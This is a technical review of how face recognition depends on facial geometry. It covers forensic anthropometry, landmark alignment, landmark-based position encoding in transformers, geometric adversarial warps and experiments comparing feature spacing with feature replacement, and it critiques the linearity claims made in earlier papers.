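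Noyes and Jenkins (2017), in *Camera-to-subject distance affects face configuration and perceived identity*, compared the effect of camera distance with the ordinary differences between two photographic sessions. They photographed 18 students from 0.32 m and 2.70 m, and again from both distances a week later. After scaling every face to the same eye separation, they measured five distances between features. The week's gap had no significant effect on any of them. Camera distance did not significantly change the distances between the eyes and nose, but the distances between the nose and mouth were larger in photographs taken from further away.

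The change was large enough to mislead people who did not know the students. When they compared two photographs of the same person, they were right 97% of the time if the camera distance was the same and 69% if it differed. Fellow students who knew them were about 97% accurate overall, even when the distance differed. Recognizing a familiar face evidently does not depend on its features being at fixed distances from one another.

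### Measuring faces in criminal cases

Forensic examiners have tried to identify suspects by measuring faces in surveillance images. Kleinberg, Vanezis and Burton (2007), in *Failure of anthropometry as a facial identification technique using high-quality photographs*, tested the method under favourable conditions. They compared a video image of a person with ten good photographs from a different camera, one of which showed the same person. They used proportions and angles derived from four landmarks (the outer corners of the eyes, the top of the nose between the eyes and the centre of the mouth). None of these measures identified people reliably enough for use in court.

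In *Exact solutions to Bayesian and maximum likelihood problems in facial identification*, Allen (2008) reports that the best single measurement picked the right person in 25% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing. Allen objected that testing measurements one at a time wastes information. Errors in different measurements are often correlated, and so are the true differences between people. Allen's method therefore converts the measurements into new ones that are uncorrelated in both respects, and scales each so that its error variance is 1. The variance between people on each new measurement then equals the ratio of between-person to within-person variance.

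Allen expresses the evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the measurements are if the image shows the suspect than if it shows somebody else. With a between-person to within-person ratio of 4, a typical genuine match on one measurement gives a likelihood ratio of √(4 + 1), or about 2.2. For ten independent measurements of the same quality, the likelihood ratios multiply to about 3,100. In Allen's simulation, combining measurements this way raised the success rate from 20% to 93%.

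The simulation assumes that the reference photographs are free of error, that the errors follow the same known distribution for every face, and that they average out to zero. Photographs from a surveillance camera at a fixed distance might roughly meet these assumptions after calibration. For photographs from unknown distances, perspective shifts many measurements together, and the errors do not average out.

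Results from real images are more modest. Kleinberg estimated that landmark marking and photography together added about 5% uncertainty to a facial proportion. She then compared 80 video images with 119 photographs using 59 proportions based on 37 landmarks. The best method, a version of the cosine, cut the number of photographs a person would need to check to five in about 75% of cases. That could help narrow a search, but Kleinberg concluded that it was not good enough for evidence in court. Bas and Smith reach a similar view because perspective can give two very different faces equal proportions, to within marking accuracy, after an examiner has scaled both to the same eye separation.

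*Reliability between measurements obtained by caliper and digital photography in facial anthropometry* (Andrade, Matos and colleagues, 2026) compared caliper measurements of 60 people with measurements from smartphone photographs taken at 1.5 m. The researchers drew the landmarks on the skin beforehand. Two examiners agreed almost perfectly when measuring the photographs, but the photographs gave much smaller values than the calipers. The absolute difference means little, because the researchers set the scale by drawing 10 mm lines on the images in presentation software.

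The average proportions differed too, which a simple error of scale can't explain because it would cancel out in a proportion. In women, the width of the nose was 48% of the distance from eye corner to mouth corner when measured with calipers, and 57% when measured in photographs. Part of the gap may come from depth, which calipers include and photographs flatten, and part from setting the horizontal and vertical scales separately. Close agreement between examiners therefore does not guarantee that a photograph gives a person's true proportions.

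### What alignment removes

To fit a photograph to the template, an aligner sends each point (x, y) to a new point (x′, y′):

x′ = ax − by + c

y′ = bx + ay + d

The numbers c and d shift the face, while a and b together set its rotation and scale. As in the Procrustes distance, the program chooses all four to minimise the sum of squared distances, here between the moved landmarks and their template positions.

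Five landmarks have ten coordinates, and the fit uses up four, leaving six free to differ between aligned faces. An affine fit can also stretch the face by different amounts in different directions, so it has six adjustable numbers and leaves four coordinates free. Warping every landmark exactly onto the template leaves no coordinates free.

| Fit to the template | Coordinates left | What still differs between symmetrical faces seen from the front |
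|---|---|---|
| Shift, scale and rotation | 6 | Eye separation, mouth width and nose height, each relative to the height from mouth to eyes |
| Affine | 4 | Mouth width relative to eye separation; nose height relative to the height from mouth to eyes |
| Full warp | 0 | None of the five positions |

Ordinary alignment leaves six coordinates, and only three are needed to describe a perfectly symmetrical face. The other three describe asymmetry. Some asymmetry is part of the person's face, but a turned head or a lopsided smile also produces it. The first three don't depend only on identity either, since nodding changes the apparent height of the nose and smiling widens the mouth.

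Even a full warp standardizes the positions of only the five alignment points, and the stretched skin could still reveal where they were. A set of 68 landmarks has 136 coordinates, and correcting for shift, rotation and scale would remove only four degrees of freedom, leaving 132.

Alignment also spreads a local change over the whole face, as the Procrustes fit did with Beth's wider eyes. Suppose Anna's own layout is the template and somebody edits her photograph to move each eye as far out as Beth's. The aligner then shrinks the entire image by about 3%, so the eyes are 38.9 pixels apart instead of 40 when the image reaches the network. The shrinking also changes parts of the face that nobody edited. A face 80 pixels wide becomes more than 2 pixels narrower, and a chin 45 pixels below the nose tip rises by 1.3 pixels.

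Moving the nose tip before alignment also shifts the rest of the face. Lowering it by 5 pixels lowers the average position of the five landmarks by 1 pixel, so alignment moves the whole face up by about that much. If the embedding changes after the edit, the network may be responding to the nose, the shift in the rest of the face, or both. Aligning the photograph before the edit, and not again afterwards, avoids this shift.

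### When alignment goes wrong

Accurate alignment mattered to recognition well before today's networks. Beumer, Tao and colleagues (2006), in *A landmark paper in face recognition*, compared a method that located 17 landmarks with one that located five. They measured the equal-error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. Random errors partly cancel in the fit, so using more landmarks lowered this rate even when the individual points were not very accurate. With the same set of landmarks, the more accurate method gave better recognition.

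Because the fit uses only five points, one bad landmark can distort the alignment considerably. If a detector placed one of Anna's mouth corners 10 pixels too low, the fit would shrink her face by 9%, tilt it by nearly 3 degrees and raise it by about 2 pixels. Such errors are most likely on small or blurred faces.

Kim, Su and colleagues (2024), in *KeyPoint Relative Position Encoding for Face Recognition*, measured how well vision transformers trained on aligned faces recognize unaligned ones. A vision transformer divides an image into a grid of patches and repeatedly updates its description of each patch with information from the others. On IJB-C, at a false accept rate of 0.01%, a plain transformer accepted 92.2% of genuine pairs when the faces were aligned and 21.6% when they were only cropped and resized.

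Such a large drop shows that the network is sensitive to the face's position and size in the image. It reveals little about relative geometry, because simple cropping and resizing mainly change the four quantities that alignment would have standardised.

### Feeding landmark positions into the network

KP-RPE, the method that Kim, Su and colleagues propose, makes a transformer less dependent on alignment by telling it where the landmarks are. The amount of information that patch i takes from patch j depends on an attention score:

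eᵢⱼ = (Qᵢ · Kⱼ + Bᵢⱼ) / √d

Qᵢ and Kⱼ are lists of d numbers that the network computes from the contents of the two patches. Bᵢⱼ is an adjustment for their positions, which in ordinary relative position encoding depends only on where patch j lies relative to patch i. If the face shifts sideways, two patches that covered an eye and the mouth may now cover a cheek and the chin, but their adjustment stays the same.

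KP-RPE recalculates the adjustments for every image. It subtracts the coordinates of each of the five landmarks from the position of patch i, which gives ten numbers. A learned formula turns these into adjustments for that patch, one for each possible position of patch j relative to it. A patch just below an eye therefore gets similar adjustments wherever the eye appears in the image.

Kim, Su and colleagues also tried a simpler version that uses the ten landmark coordinates without relating them to each patch. The figures are the shares of genuine IJB-C pairs accepted at a false accept rate of 0.01%.

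| Network | Aligned faces | Unaligned faces |
|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 92.2% | 21.6% |
| With relative position encoding | 92.7% | 34.7% |
| With landmark coordinates only | 91.0% | 14.9% |
| With full KP-RPE | 94.2% | 91.9% |

Full KP-RPE almost eliminates the loss of accuracy from skipping alignment. Its advantage is much smaller on aligned faces, and it disappeared on this benchmark when the researchers used a larger network and more training data (97.13% with KP-RPE and 97.14% without). On TinyFace, a dataset of very small faces where alignment often fails, KP-RPE still raised the larger network's Rank-1 accuracy by one percentage point.

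The landmarks could produce these gains just by locating the parts of the face, while the pixels in those parts supply the identity, so the gains do not show that the network recognises people by their landmark geometry. The simpler version in the table fits this explanation, because it received the same coordinates, and so the same relative geometry, but did slightly worse than the plain transformer. This is only suggestive, since adjusting attention may be a poor way to pass on facial proportions.

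In its supplement, *KeyPoint Relative Position Embedding for Face Recognition* offers stronger evidence from an experiment that reduced the number of landmarks from five to two. Two points have only four coordinates, and correcting for shift, rotation and scale removes all the information in them, so two landmarks reveal nothing about facial proportions. Yet Rank-1 accuracy on TinyFace was 69.3% with two landmarks, compared with 68.2% with none and 69.9% with five. About three-fifths of the improvement therefore came without any information about proportions. On sharper photographs, the number of landmarks changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, with no clear trend.

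The supplement also reports a test with inaccurate landmarks. Accuracy on CFP-FP, which pairs frontal photographs with profiles, fell by about 1.5 percentage points when the landmark error was more than twice the average for a set of difficult images. Kim, Su and colleagues conclude that KP-RPE depends on the landmarks but tolerates realistic errors in their positions. One reason is that a misplaced landmark affects only its own part of the calculation, whereas in ordinary alignment it shifts every pixel in the image.

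The test cannot separate the use of landmarks to locate features from the use of their geometry. The researchers describe the disturbance as noise, but the printed formula multiplies every coordinate by the same factor, which would enlarge the layout without changing its proportions. If they did add random noise, it would have disturbed both the proportions and the apparent location of each feature. A more direct test would replace each person's landmarks with the standard template, shifted, scaled and rotated to fit the face. If accuracy held up, the network would need the landmarks only to locate features.

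KP-RPE could still pass on some identity information, because two people with different proportions receive different adjustments. Kim, Su and colleagues think this happens when they apply the method to gait recognition, which identifies people by how they walk. The landmarks there are 17 body joints, and KP-RPE raised Rank-1 accuracy from 67.1% to 68.2%. They attribute much of the gain to the information that joint positions carry about body shape and walking posture. But their gait network receives only silhouettes as images, so it has far less other information to use than a face recogniser does.

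For surveillance video, the same researchers also use landmarks when combining the embeddings of several frames. They give less weight to frames whose landmarks lie far from the template and to frames with lower face-detection confidence. With one large network, this raised Rank-1 accuracy on the IJB-S surveillance benchmark from 66.0% to 72.8%. The weighting treats distance from the template as a sign of a poor image, even though a person's own proportions also move landmarks away from the template.

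Later systems handle misalignment in different ways. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025), which combines face, body shape and gait to recognise people from far away, uses KP-RPE because faces in such images are hard to align. *SapiensID* (2025) does not use alignment and accepts images of people whether or not the face is visible. A network without alignment receives all ten coordinates of the five landmarks, and has to learn that a face's position and size in the picture do not indicate whose face it is.

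## How a network's score changes when landmarks are moved

In *Fast Geometrically-Perturbed Adversarial Faces*, Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2018) moved the landmarks in a very large collection of photographs and recorded how a recogniser's output changed. They concluded that recognisers tell people apart by relative geometry, and that recognisers' predictions are "highly linear around the original landmark locations". The experiments show that a network can be sensitive to warps that move landmarks, but they don't establish that the response is linear, or whether the network used the geometry or reacted to the distortion of the picture.

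### Moving one property of the face at a time

The network was FaceNet, a recogniser that Schroff and colleagues introduced in 2015. Dabouei and colleagues trained it as a classifier instead of an embedding model. One copy learned from VGGFace2 (3.3 million photographs of 9,101 people) and another from CASIA-WebFace (494,000 web photographs of 10,575 people). The test photographs also came from CASIA-WebFace. The classifier gives each person n on its list a score zₙ and converts the scores into probabilities:

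p(Anna) = exp(z for Anna) / Σ exp(zₙ)

The experiment therefore measured the probability of the correct person, and not the similarity between two photographs.

The program dlib located 68 landmarks on each face. The researchers then varied eight properties, one at a time. Four were positions: the distance between the eyes (the eyebrows moved with them), the height of the eyes and eyebrows, the sideways offset of the nose, and the sideways offset of the mouth. The other four were the sizes of the jaw, mouth, nose and eyes.

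Changing a property gives some landmarks new positions, and a thin plate spline then calculates where the rest of the picture should go. The name refers to a thin sheet of metal that bends as little as possible while passing through a set of fixed points. A point (x, y) moves to a new horizontal position

x′ = a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + Σ cᵢ U(rᵢ), with U(r) = r² log r

where rᵢ is the distance from the point to landmark i. A second formula of the same form gives the new vertical position. The program chooses the numbers a and c so that every landmark lands exactly where it should and the picture bends as little as possible in between. With 68 landmarks, each formula has 71 such numbers.

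The first three terms can shift, stretch and shear the whole image, and the sum adds local bending. Because U does not fade with distance, moving a single landmark shifts pixels across much of the picture. If the nose moves left while the eyes and mouth stay put, the skin stretches on one side of it and compresses on the other. The 68-point set has no landmarks on the forehead or in the hair, so nothing holds those areas in place when the eyebrows move.

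Dabouei and colleagues averaged the classifier's probability for the correct person over all the faces it had recognised before the warp. For each of the eight properties, the average was highest near the real position or size.

Some of these properties have little to do with identity. People differ in eye separation and in the size of their features, but hardly anybody's nose sits far to one side. An off-centre nose in a photograph usually means that the head has turned. A lower probability after moving the nose sideways is therefore weak evidence that the network identifies people by their proportions.

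### What the slope depends on

Write S for the network's output and fᵢ for the displacement of landmark i in pixels. For small displacements,

S(f) ≈ S(0) + Σ gᵢ · fᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient for landmark i, a pair of numbers for how fast the output rises as the landmark moves sideways or up. If the output rises by 0.02 for each pixel that an eye corner moves outwards, a move of 2 pixels should raise it by 0.04. The response is locally linear if this approximation stays accurate over a useful range of movements.

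The network does not receive the displacements, however. The warp changes the pixels, and the pixels change the output. By the chain rule,

gᵢ = − Σ hᵢ(u) · (∂S/∂I(u)) · ∇I(u)

where the sum runs over all pixels u. The first factor, hᵢ(u), is how far the picture moves at pixel u when landmark i moves by one pixel. The second is how much the output changes when pixel u gets brighter. The third is the brightness slope, which is how quickly the picture gets lighter or darker around u. (The minus sign is there because a picture that slides to the right brings to each pixel the brightness of its left-hand neighbour.)

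Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, derived the corresponding formula for warps that can move each pixel separately. They noted that the resulting displacements are concentrated on edges. On evenly coloured skin, brightness barely changes from one pixel to the next, so shifting the skin leaves the pixel values almost unchanged.

Suppose 20 pixels lie along the lower edge of Anna's eyebrow, where the brightness changes by 60 units per pixel on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Raising the eyebrow by half a pixel changes the brightness of each of these pixels by 30 units. If each unit of change at a pixel changes the output by 0.0002, the output changes by 20 × 30 × 0.0002 = 0.12. On her cheek, where the brightness changes by 1 unit per pixel, the same half-pixel movement across 20 pixels changes the output by 0.002. The output changes 60 times as much for the eyebrow, even though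 the network is equally sensitive to brightness in both places.

Plucking the lowest hairs of the eyebrow would change those 20 pixels in much the same way. So a network that responded to the thickness of Anna's eyebrows, but not to their distance from her eyes, could still have a large gradient for the eyebrow landmarks. A network with a large gradient may still use geometry, since a network that works from pixels can only detect a landmark's position through the edges around it. But the size of the gradient does not show whether the network responds to thickness or distance.

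### Is the response linear?

The average curve cannot be linear at its highest point. The slope of a smooth curve is zero there, so the first-order term disappears, and what remains is the curvature:

S(t) ≈ S(0) − ½ k t²

where t is the change in the property and k measures how sharply the curve bends. A curve could also climb in a straight line to a sharp corner and fall in a straight line on the other side. Averaging over thousands of photographs would normally round off such a corner, unless every photograph had its corner in the same place.

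A network's output may change steeply and in a fairly straight line for individual photographs, even if these changes cancel in the average. Let t be the number of pixels by which an editor has moved the eyes apart. If the output is 0.80 + 0.05t − 0.02t² for one photograph and 0.80 − 0.05t − 0.02t² for another, the linear terms cancel when the two are averaged.

| Change in eye separation (pixels) | First photograph | Second photograph | Average |
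|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| +1 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| +2 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

At the original eye separation, the slopes for the two photographs are 0.05 per pixel in opposite directions, so their average is zero. The average output peaks at this separation, but the output for the first photograph peaks with the eyes 1.25 pixels further apart, and the output for the second peaks with them 1.25 pixels closer together. The published average is therefore compatible with linear responses in individual photographs, but it is not evidence for them. It also does not show that the output for a given person peaks at that person's own proportions.

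Plotting probabilities instead of scores makes it harder to judge whether a response is linear. Suppose the classifier chose only between Anna and Beth, and Anna's lead in the scores z started at 4 and fell by 1 for each pixel a landmark moved. Over the first four pixels, the probability of Anna would fall from 0.98 to 0.95, 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. The lead falls in a straight line, but the probability falls slowly at first and then faster.

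A proper test of linearity would measure the curvature for each photograph separately. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a measure called normalised curvature, which is the size of the second derivative divided by the size of the first. For the first photograph in the table, the second derivative has size 0.04 and the first has size 0.05, so the normalised curvature is 0.8 per pixel. The curved part of the response, as a share of the linear part, is half the normalised curvature times the distance moved, which gives 40% after one pixel and 80% after two. Each of Beth's eyes was 2 pixels further out than Anna's, and a linear formula would describe this photograph's response badly over that range.

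Even if the curvature turned out to be low, landmarks might not be the reason. A network may respond roughly linearly to moving a nose just because it responds that way to any small change in its input. Many networks consist of units whose response is made up of straight segments. Zhang and Wu (2020) explain in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* that such a network divides the space of possible images into many small regions and applies a different linear function in each. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports that image classifiers behave much like linear ones in most random directions and curve strongly in only a few. Dabouei and colleagues themselves mention that Goodfellow and others found a linear trend for changes in pixel brightness in 2014.

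Networks are not always close to linear, either. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that training networks on deliberately perturbed images makes them much more linear around their data. Networks with ordinary training, such as the FaceNet classifier in the interpolation experiment, must therefore have considerable curvature in at least some directions. Only measurement can show whether landmark movements are among those directions.

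*Face representation by deep learning* (2019) described each face by 50 numbers and found that a linear formula could use these numbers to predict the last-layer responses of six networks. In verification tests, the predicted responses worked nearly as well as the real ones. This result concerns differences between many faces, so a network's response to moving the landmarks in any single photograph could still be strongly nonlinear.

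### Why the average might peak at the original positions anyway

Dabouei and colleagues excluded every face that the classifier got wrong before the warp, which biases the results toward a peak in accuracy at the original landmark positions. Suppose the classifier had a 90% chance of being right after any warp, regardless of how the landmarks moved or whether it was right before. Accuracy on the selected photographs would then be 100% at the original positions and 90% everywhere else, so there would be a peak even though geometry made no difference. In practice, a slightly warped photograph produces nearly the same output as the original, so accuracy would decline gradually.

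The choice of test photographs probably had a similar effect. They came from the same collection as the training data, and the paper does not mention keeping any of them out of training. If the network was trained on these photographs, training raised the probability it gives the correct person for those exact images, with the landmarks in their original positions. Almost any alteration, even one unrelated to geometry, would then tend to lower that probability.

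The warps also damage the skin texture and may produce faces unlike those the network was trained on. *ARoFace* (2024) notes that images are normally aligned before training, which keeps the landmarks at consistent positions. A nose far from its usual place would be unfamiliar input to a network trained this way, and that alone might make its answer less confident.

Dabouei and colleagues did not report a control that distorted the image but left the landmarks in place, so the drop in score could come from the new geometry, the damage to the texture, or both.

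The paper's background claim, that landmark positions in a face image are highly discriminative, also has little support. The paper cites a 2004 study by Irfanoglu and colleagues on recognition from 3D facial surfaces, not photographs. The older experiments with hand-marked photographs are better evidence for the claim, but they did not involve neural networks. Dabouei and colleagues originally concluded that landmark locations contain "the most discriminative information" for identifying a person, but changed this to "highly discriminative information" in the version they published in 2019. Supporting the original wording would have required comparing landmarks with texture, which neither experiment in the paper does.

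### Letting a program choose the warp

In a second experiment, the researchers searched for the landmark movements that would most lower the classifier's probability for the correct person. They used the gradient to move landmarks step by step, with a penalty on the average squared displacement to keep the faces from becoming too distorted. In another version, they only shifted and resized whole features, such as the mouth, and used no penalty. The table gives the share of photographs for which the classifier's answer changed.

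| Landmarks that could move | Moved separately | Moved as whole features |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.86% | 99.96% |
| Nose | 82.50% | 89.37% |
| Eyebrows | 61.92% | 79.45% |
| Eyes | 55.59% | 83.06% |
| Mouth | 49.27% | 77.13% |
| Jaw | 12.54% | 49.26% |

These figures measure worst-case sensitivity. For almost every photograph, some pattern of landmark movements changes the network's answer, but that pattern may never occur in a real photograph, where a smile or a turned head moves the landmarks together in characteristic ways. The test is also easy to fail, because the answer changes as soon as any of the other 10,574 people on the list gets a higher probability than the correct person.

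The published results list the number of steps and the final probabilities but not the average displacement of the landmarks, which matters a great deal. Without it, we cannot tell whether the movements were smaller than the one-pixel errors typical of landmark placement or larger than the differences between people.

The ranking of the regions needs caution too. Contrast might explain part of it, because nostrils and eyebrows have strong edges, while the edge of the jaw can be faint or hidden by hair. The network may also make little use of the outline of the face. The number of landmarks does not explain the ranking, since the nose has nine and the jaw seventeen. The order depends on the method. Eyebrows rank ahead of eyes when the landmarks move separately, and behind them when whole features move. With whole features, the program needed about 38 steps on average for the jaw and 11 for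 the nose, which suggests that it had to change the jaw much more.

A method can achieve a high overall success rate without using landmarks. Dabouei and colleagues compared their landmark-based method with an earlier one by Xiao and colleagues, which can move every pixel separately and changed the network's answer for 99.18% of the photographs. Their own method changed it for 99.86%, but they did not match the two methods for the size of the distortion, so the small difference is not evidence either way on whether landmarks are especially important.

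Alaifari and colleagues obtained similar rates with pictures of everyday objects and animals, which had no defined landmarks. Their warps changed the answers of two standard classifiers on 98.9% and 99.8% of the images the classifiers had got right. The largest shift anywhere in the image averaged about 0.6 pixels, in images 299 and 224 pixels wide. Ordinary image classifiers are evidently very sensitive to well-chosen warps, so one would expect a rate close to 100% on faces whether or not the network had learned anything about facial proportions.

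Typical warps have a much weaker effect. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, applied random smooth warps, which shifted the picture by about one pixel, to several well-known image collections. They compared the effect with that of random noise that changed the pixels by the same total amount:

R = average of ‖F(warped) − F(original)‖² / average of ‖F(noisy) − F(original)‖²

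R is the squared change in the network's output, F, when an image is warped, divided by the squared change when equally strong noise is added. Before training, R was close to 1, so warps and noise had about the same effect. After training, it was usually between 0.01 and 0.1 for modern networks, which means a warp changed the output roughly 3 to 10 times less than noise did. Networks that made fewer errors on a standard set of small pictures also tended to have a lower R.

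A network can therefore be stable under typical warps and still misclassify images under a few carefully chosen ones. Petrini and colleagues did not test faces, and the results for faces might well be different. A good object classifier should ignore slight stretching, since a stretched cat is still a cat. But slightly stretching a face may give it somebody else's proportions, so a recogniser that used geometry would have to stay sensitive to at least some smooth warps.

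### Other recognisers and later papers

In *AdvFaces*, Deb, Zhang and Jain (2019) tested whether such warps also mislead other recognisers. They trained a classifier on LFW and used the whole-feature method to find warps that misled it. Five other recognisers then compared the warped photographs with ordinary photographs of the same people, using thresholds that accept 0.1% of impostor pairs.

| Recogniser | Genuine pairs rejected after the warp |
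|---|---|
| SphereFace | 29.49% |
| FaceNet | 23.34% |
| Commercial system A | 8.89% |
| Commercial system B | 5.05% |
| ArcFace | 3.43% |

ArcFace still accepted more than 96% of the pairs, although the warps were clearly visible. The warped photographs averaged 0.82 on a common measure of image similarity, where 1 means identical. The recognisers would presumably have rejected some of the failed pairs even without a warp. Deb and colleagues concluded that the best recognisers are robust to this kind of distortion.

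That conclusion goes a little too far, because the program designed the warps to fool a different network. Warps designed to fool ArcFace itself might have caused many more rejections. Still, if the warps worked on the first classifier by giving each face somebody else's proportions, they should also have caused errors in other recognisers that depend on proportions. Either the warps mostly exploited peculiarities of the first classifier, the change in proportions was too small to push a genuine pair's score below ArcFace's threshold, or ArcFace depends little on proportions.

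SphereFace was also trained with an angular margin and did worst of the five, so the margin alone does not explain the robustness. The recognisers also differed in training data and design, so the table does not isolate any single cause.

Later papers repeat the claim about linearity without testing it. *Robust Facial Landmark Detection via Aggregation on Geometrically Manipulated Faces* (Iranmanesh, Dabouei and colleagues, 2020) describes recognition as highly linear around the landmark coordinates and cites the 2018 paper as proof, but its own experiments use warped faces to train a better landmark detector. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*, a survey by Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020), summarises the method and the success rates. *AdvBiom* (Deb, Mistry and Parthe, 2023) reprints the 2019 figures for the five recognisers instead of measuring them again.

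Nobody seems to have directly replicated the eight-property experiment on a recogniser trained with a margin objective such as ArcFace. It is less certain whether anybody has repeated it on a vision transformer. The best-known result on how recognisers respond to landmark positions is therefore based on one type of network from 2018, trained as a classifier.

Present-day face recognition networks have much in common, which is some reason to think a result on one would apply to others. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* reports that a simple linear formula can translate one network's embeddings into another's. Without the translation, comparing embeddings from two networks was no better than guessing. With it, the system accepted an average of 96.7% of genuine LFW pairs at a false accept rate of 1%, but only 64.2% on CFP, a collection that includes faces in profile.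 Networks that agree on ordinary photographs may also still disagree on warped ones, as the very different rejection rates of FaceNet and ArcFace suggest.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

A better experiment would use photographs of people who were not in the training data and compare embeddings instead of classifier probabilities. It would include all genuine pairs, whether or not the network accepted them beforehand. The researchers would align each photograph only before the warp. They would test a FaceNet-type network, a margin-trained network and a transformer, and report the slope and curvature for individual photographs as well as the average.

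The control warps would bend the skin between the landmarks and leave all 68 landmarks in place. The researchers would scale them to change the pixels by the same total amount as the landmark warps and stretch the skin about as much. They could then use a version of Petrini and colleagues' ratio, dividing the network's response to the landmark warps by its response to the control warps. A value near 1 would mean that the network responds to moved landmarks no more than to distortion in general.

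A value well above 1 would be harder to interpret, because the network might be using landmark positions or might just be more sensitive to any change near the eyes and nose than to changes in the cheeks. Bending a cheek also changes the shape of the face, so the control would alter some identity information.

Moving the same landmarks in two opposite directions would avoid most of these problems. Suppose Anna's landmarks in one photograph differ from their average positions in her other photographs, perhaps because she was smiling slightly. One warp moves them part of the way towards that average, and another moves them equally far in the opposite direction. Both warps distort the same parts of the face by about the same amount, but only the first brings the face closer to Anna's usual proportions.

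If f is the displacement towards the average and −f the displacement away from it, the scores against her other photographs are approximately

S(f) = S(0) + G − D

S(−f) = S(0) − G − D

where G is the effect of the direction and D is the cost of the distortion, which is the same for both. Half the difference between the two scores gives G, and the drop from the original score to their average gives D. If the original score is 0.60, the score after moving towards the average 0.61, and the score after moving away 0.53, then G is 0.04 and D is 0.03.

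For a single photograph, G could still reflect a chance effect of local edges, as with the plucked eyebrow. Across many photographs of many people, these effects should cancel, because they are unrelated to each person's own average. A network that only reacts to distortion would therefore have a clear D and an average G close to zero. If G were reliably positive, the network would be responding to how closely the geometry matches that of the person's other photographs.

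The landmarks would have to move by realistic amounts, such as the amounts by which they differ between real photographs of one person. The researchers would also need to leave the photograph they are warping out of that person's average, and to compare the result with warping towards a different person's average. Moving landmarks towards anybody's average makes a face more typical, which could raise its score for reasons unrelated to identity. Moving the landmarks in a photograph of Anna towards her own average would therefore have to raise the score more than moving them equally far towards Beth's.

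## Changing the spacing of features compared with changing the features

A warp that moves landmarks also distorts the skin around them, so either change could have caused the network's response. Psychologists who study human face recognition instead move the features in some photographs, replace them with another person's features in others, and measure which change affects recognition more. Face recognition networks respond to both changes. In the most direct experiment, they responded more to spacing, but the spacing edits were also larger, and other results suggest that networks respond more to the features themselves.

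### Why psychologists thought spacing mattered

All faces share the same arrangement, with two eyes above a nose above a mouth. Since this arrangement cannot distinguish people, many psychologists concluded that small differences in the distances between features must do so. In *Arguments against a 'configural processing' account of familiar face recognition* (2015), Burton, Schweinberger and colleagues trace how this idea spread, although they reject it. Early experiments had shown that people recognise familiar faces in pictures too blurred to show the features clearly, and that they notice small shifts in the features' positions. Turning a face upside down makes it hard to recognise and also makes people less sensitive to the spacing of its features. In 1986 Diamond and Carey proposed that inversion impairs recognition so much because people tell faces apart by this spacing.

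The evidence for spacing was indirect. Inversion might impair recognition and the perception of spacing for separate reasons, and a blurred photograph still shows broad patterns of light and dark as well as the distances between features. Psychologists also cited holistic processing, the tendency to see a face as a whole. If an experimenter joins the top half of one face to the bottom half of another, viewers tend to see a new person and find it hard to judge either half alone. But as Burton and colleagues point out, people could see a face as a whole without measuring the distances within it.

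### Moving features and replacing them

Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024) applied the psychologists' comparison to networks in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*. They used frontal photographs of 144 women, with 48 as target faces and the other 96 as donors, two for each target.

They edited each target in eight ways using Photoshop. Four edits changed the spacing by moving the eyes closer together or further apart, or the mouth up or down. The other four replaced the eyes or the mouth with those of one of the two donors, blending the edges so that differences in skin tone and lighting would not reveal the edit. This produced 384 images.

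The researchers then paired images with opposite edits. One pair showed the same woman with her eyes moved closer together and farther apart, and another showed her with the first and second donors' mouths. Each target supplied four pairs, 192 in total. The pairs did not include the unedited photograph.

Two face-trained networks, an Inception network and a ResNet, turned every image into an embedding of 512 numbers. The distance between the two images in a pair was one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The table gives the F statistic for each effect, which compares the variation the effect explains with the variation it leaves unexplained. With 48 faces, chance alone would rarely produce an F above about 4.

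| Effect on the distance between embeddings | Inception | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing edits compared with feature edits | 164.73 | 206.05 |
| Lower face compared with upper face | 22.00 | 9.80 |
| Interaction between type of edit and part of the face | 31.49 | 10.42 |

Spacing edits separated the embeddings more than feature edits did. Edits to the lower face had more effect than edits to the upper face, but only when they changed the spacing, so moving the mouth had the largest effect. The individual pairs that differed most in one network also tended to differ most in the other (a correlation of 0.92).

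The F values in the first row imply that the average difference between spacing and feature edits was about twice its standard deviation across faces, so the difference probably appeared in nearly every face. But an F statistic does not measure how large the difference is compared with the distance between two people.

Strehle and colleagues also checked whether the spacing edits had changed the photographs more than the feature edits had. They listed the red, green and blue values of every pixel in each image and calculated the same cosine distance between these lists. The spacing edits had changed the pixels more, though the difference was only slightly more consistent than chance would explain (F = 5.52). The distance between embeddings was about the same as the distance between pixel lists for feature edits, but clearly larger for spacing edits. The researchers concluded that the networks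 amplify differences in spacing and leave differences in features unchanged.

### Were the edits comparable?

Strehle and colleagues judged the size of the spacing edits by eye, with no numerical limit, stopping when a face looked just noticeably different from the original. The two images in each pair were edited in opposite directions, so they differed by about twice that amount. The feature edits had no equivalent rule, and a target's two donors might happen to have similar eyes. The researchers acknowledge that they made larger changes in the spacing condition. They decided against matching the number of altered pixels because some faces would have looked unnatural.

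The pixel comparison cannot fully correct for this, because the pixel distance between two images is a poor measure of how far a feature has moved. Suppose the dark line between Anna's lips is 2 pixels thick. Moving it down by 2 pixels darkens the pixels it moves to and lightens the ones it leaves. Moving it down by 6 pixels changes the same number of pixels by about the same amount, although the line moves three times as far. A network that responded in proportion to the movement would then seem to amplify changes in spacing, because its response would keep growing after the pixel distance had stopped.

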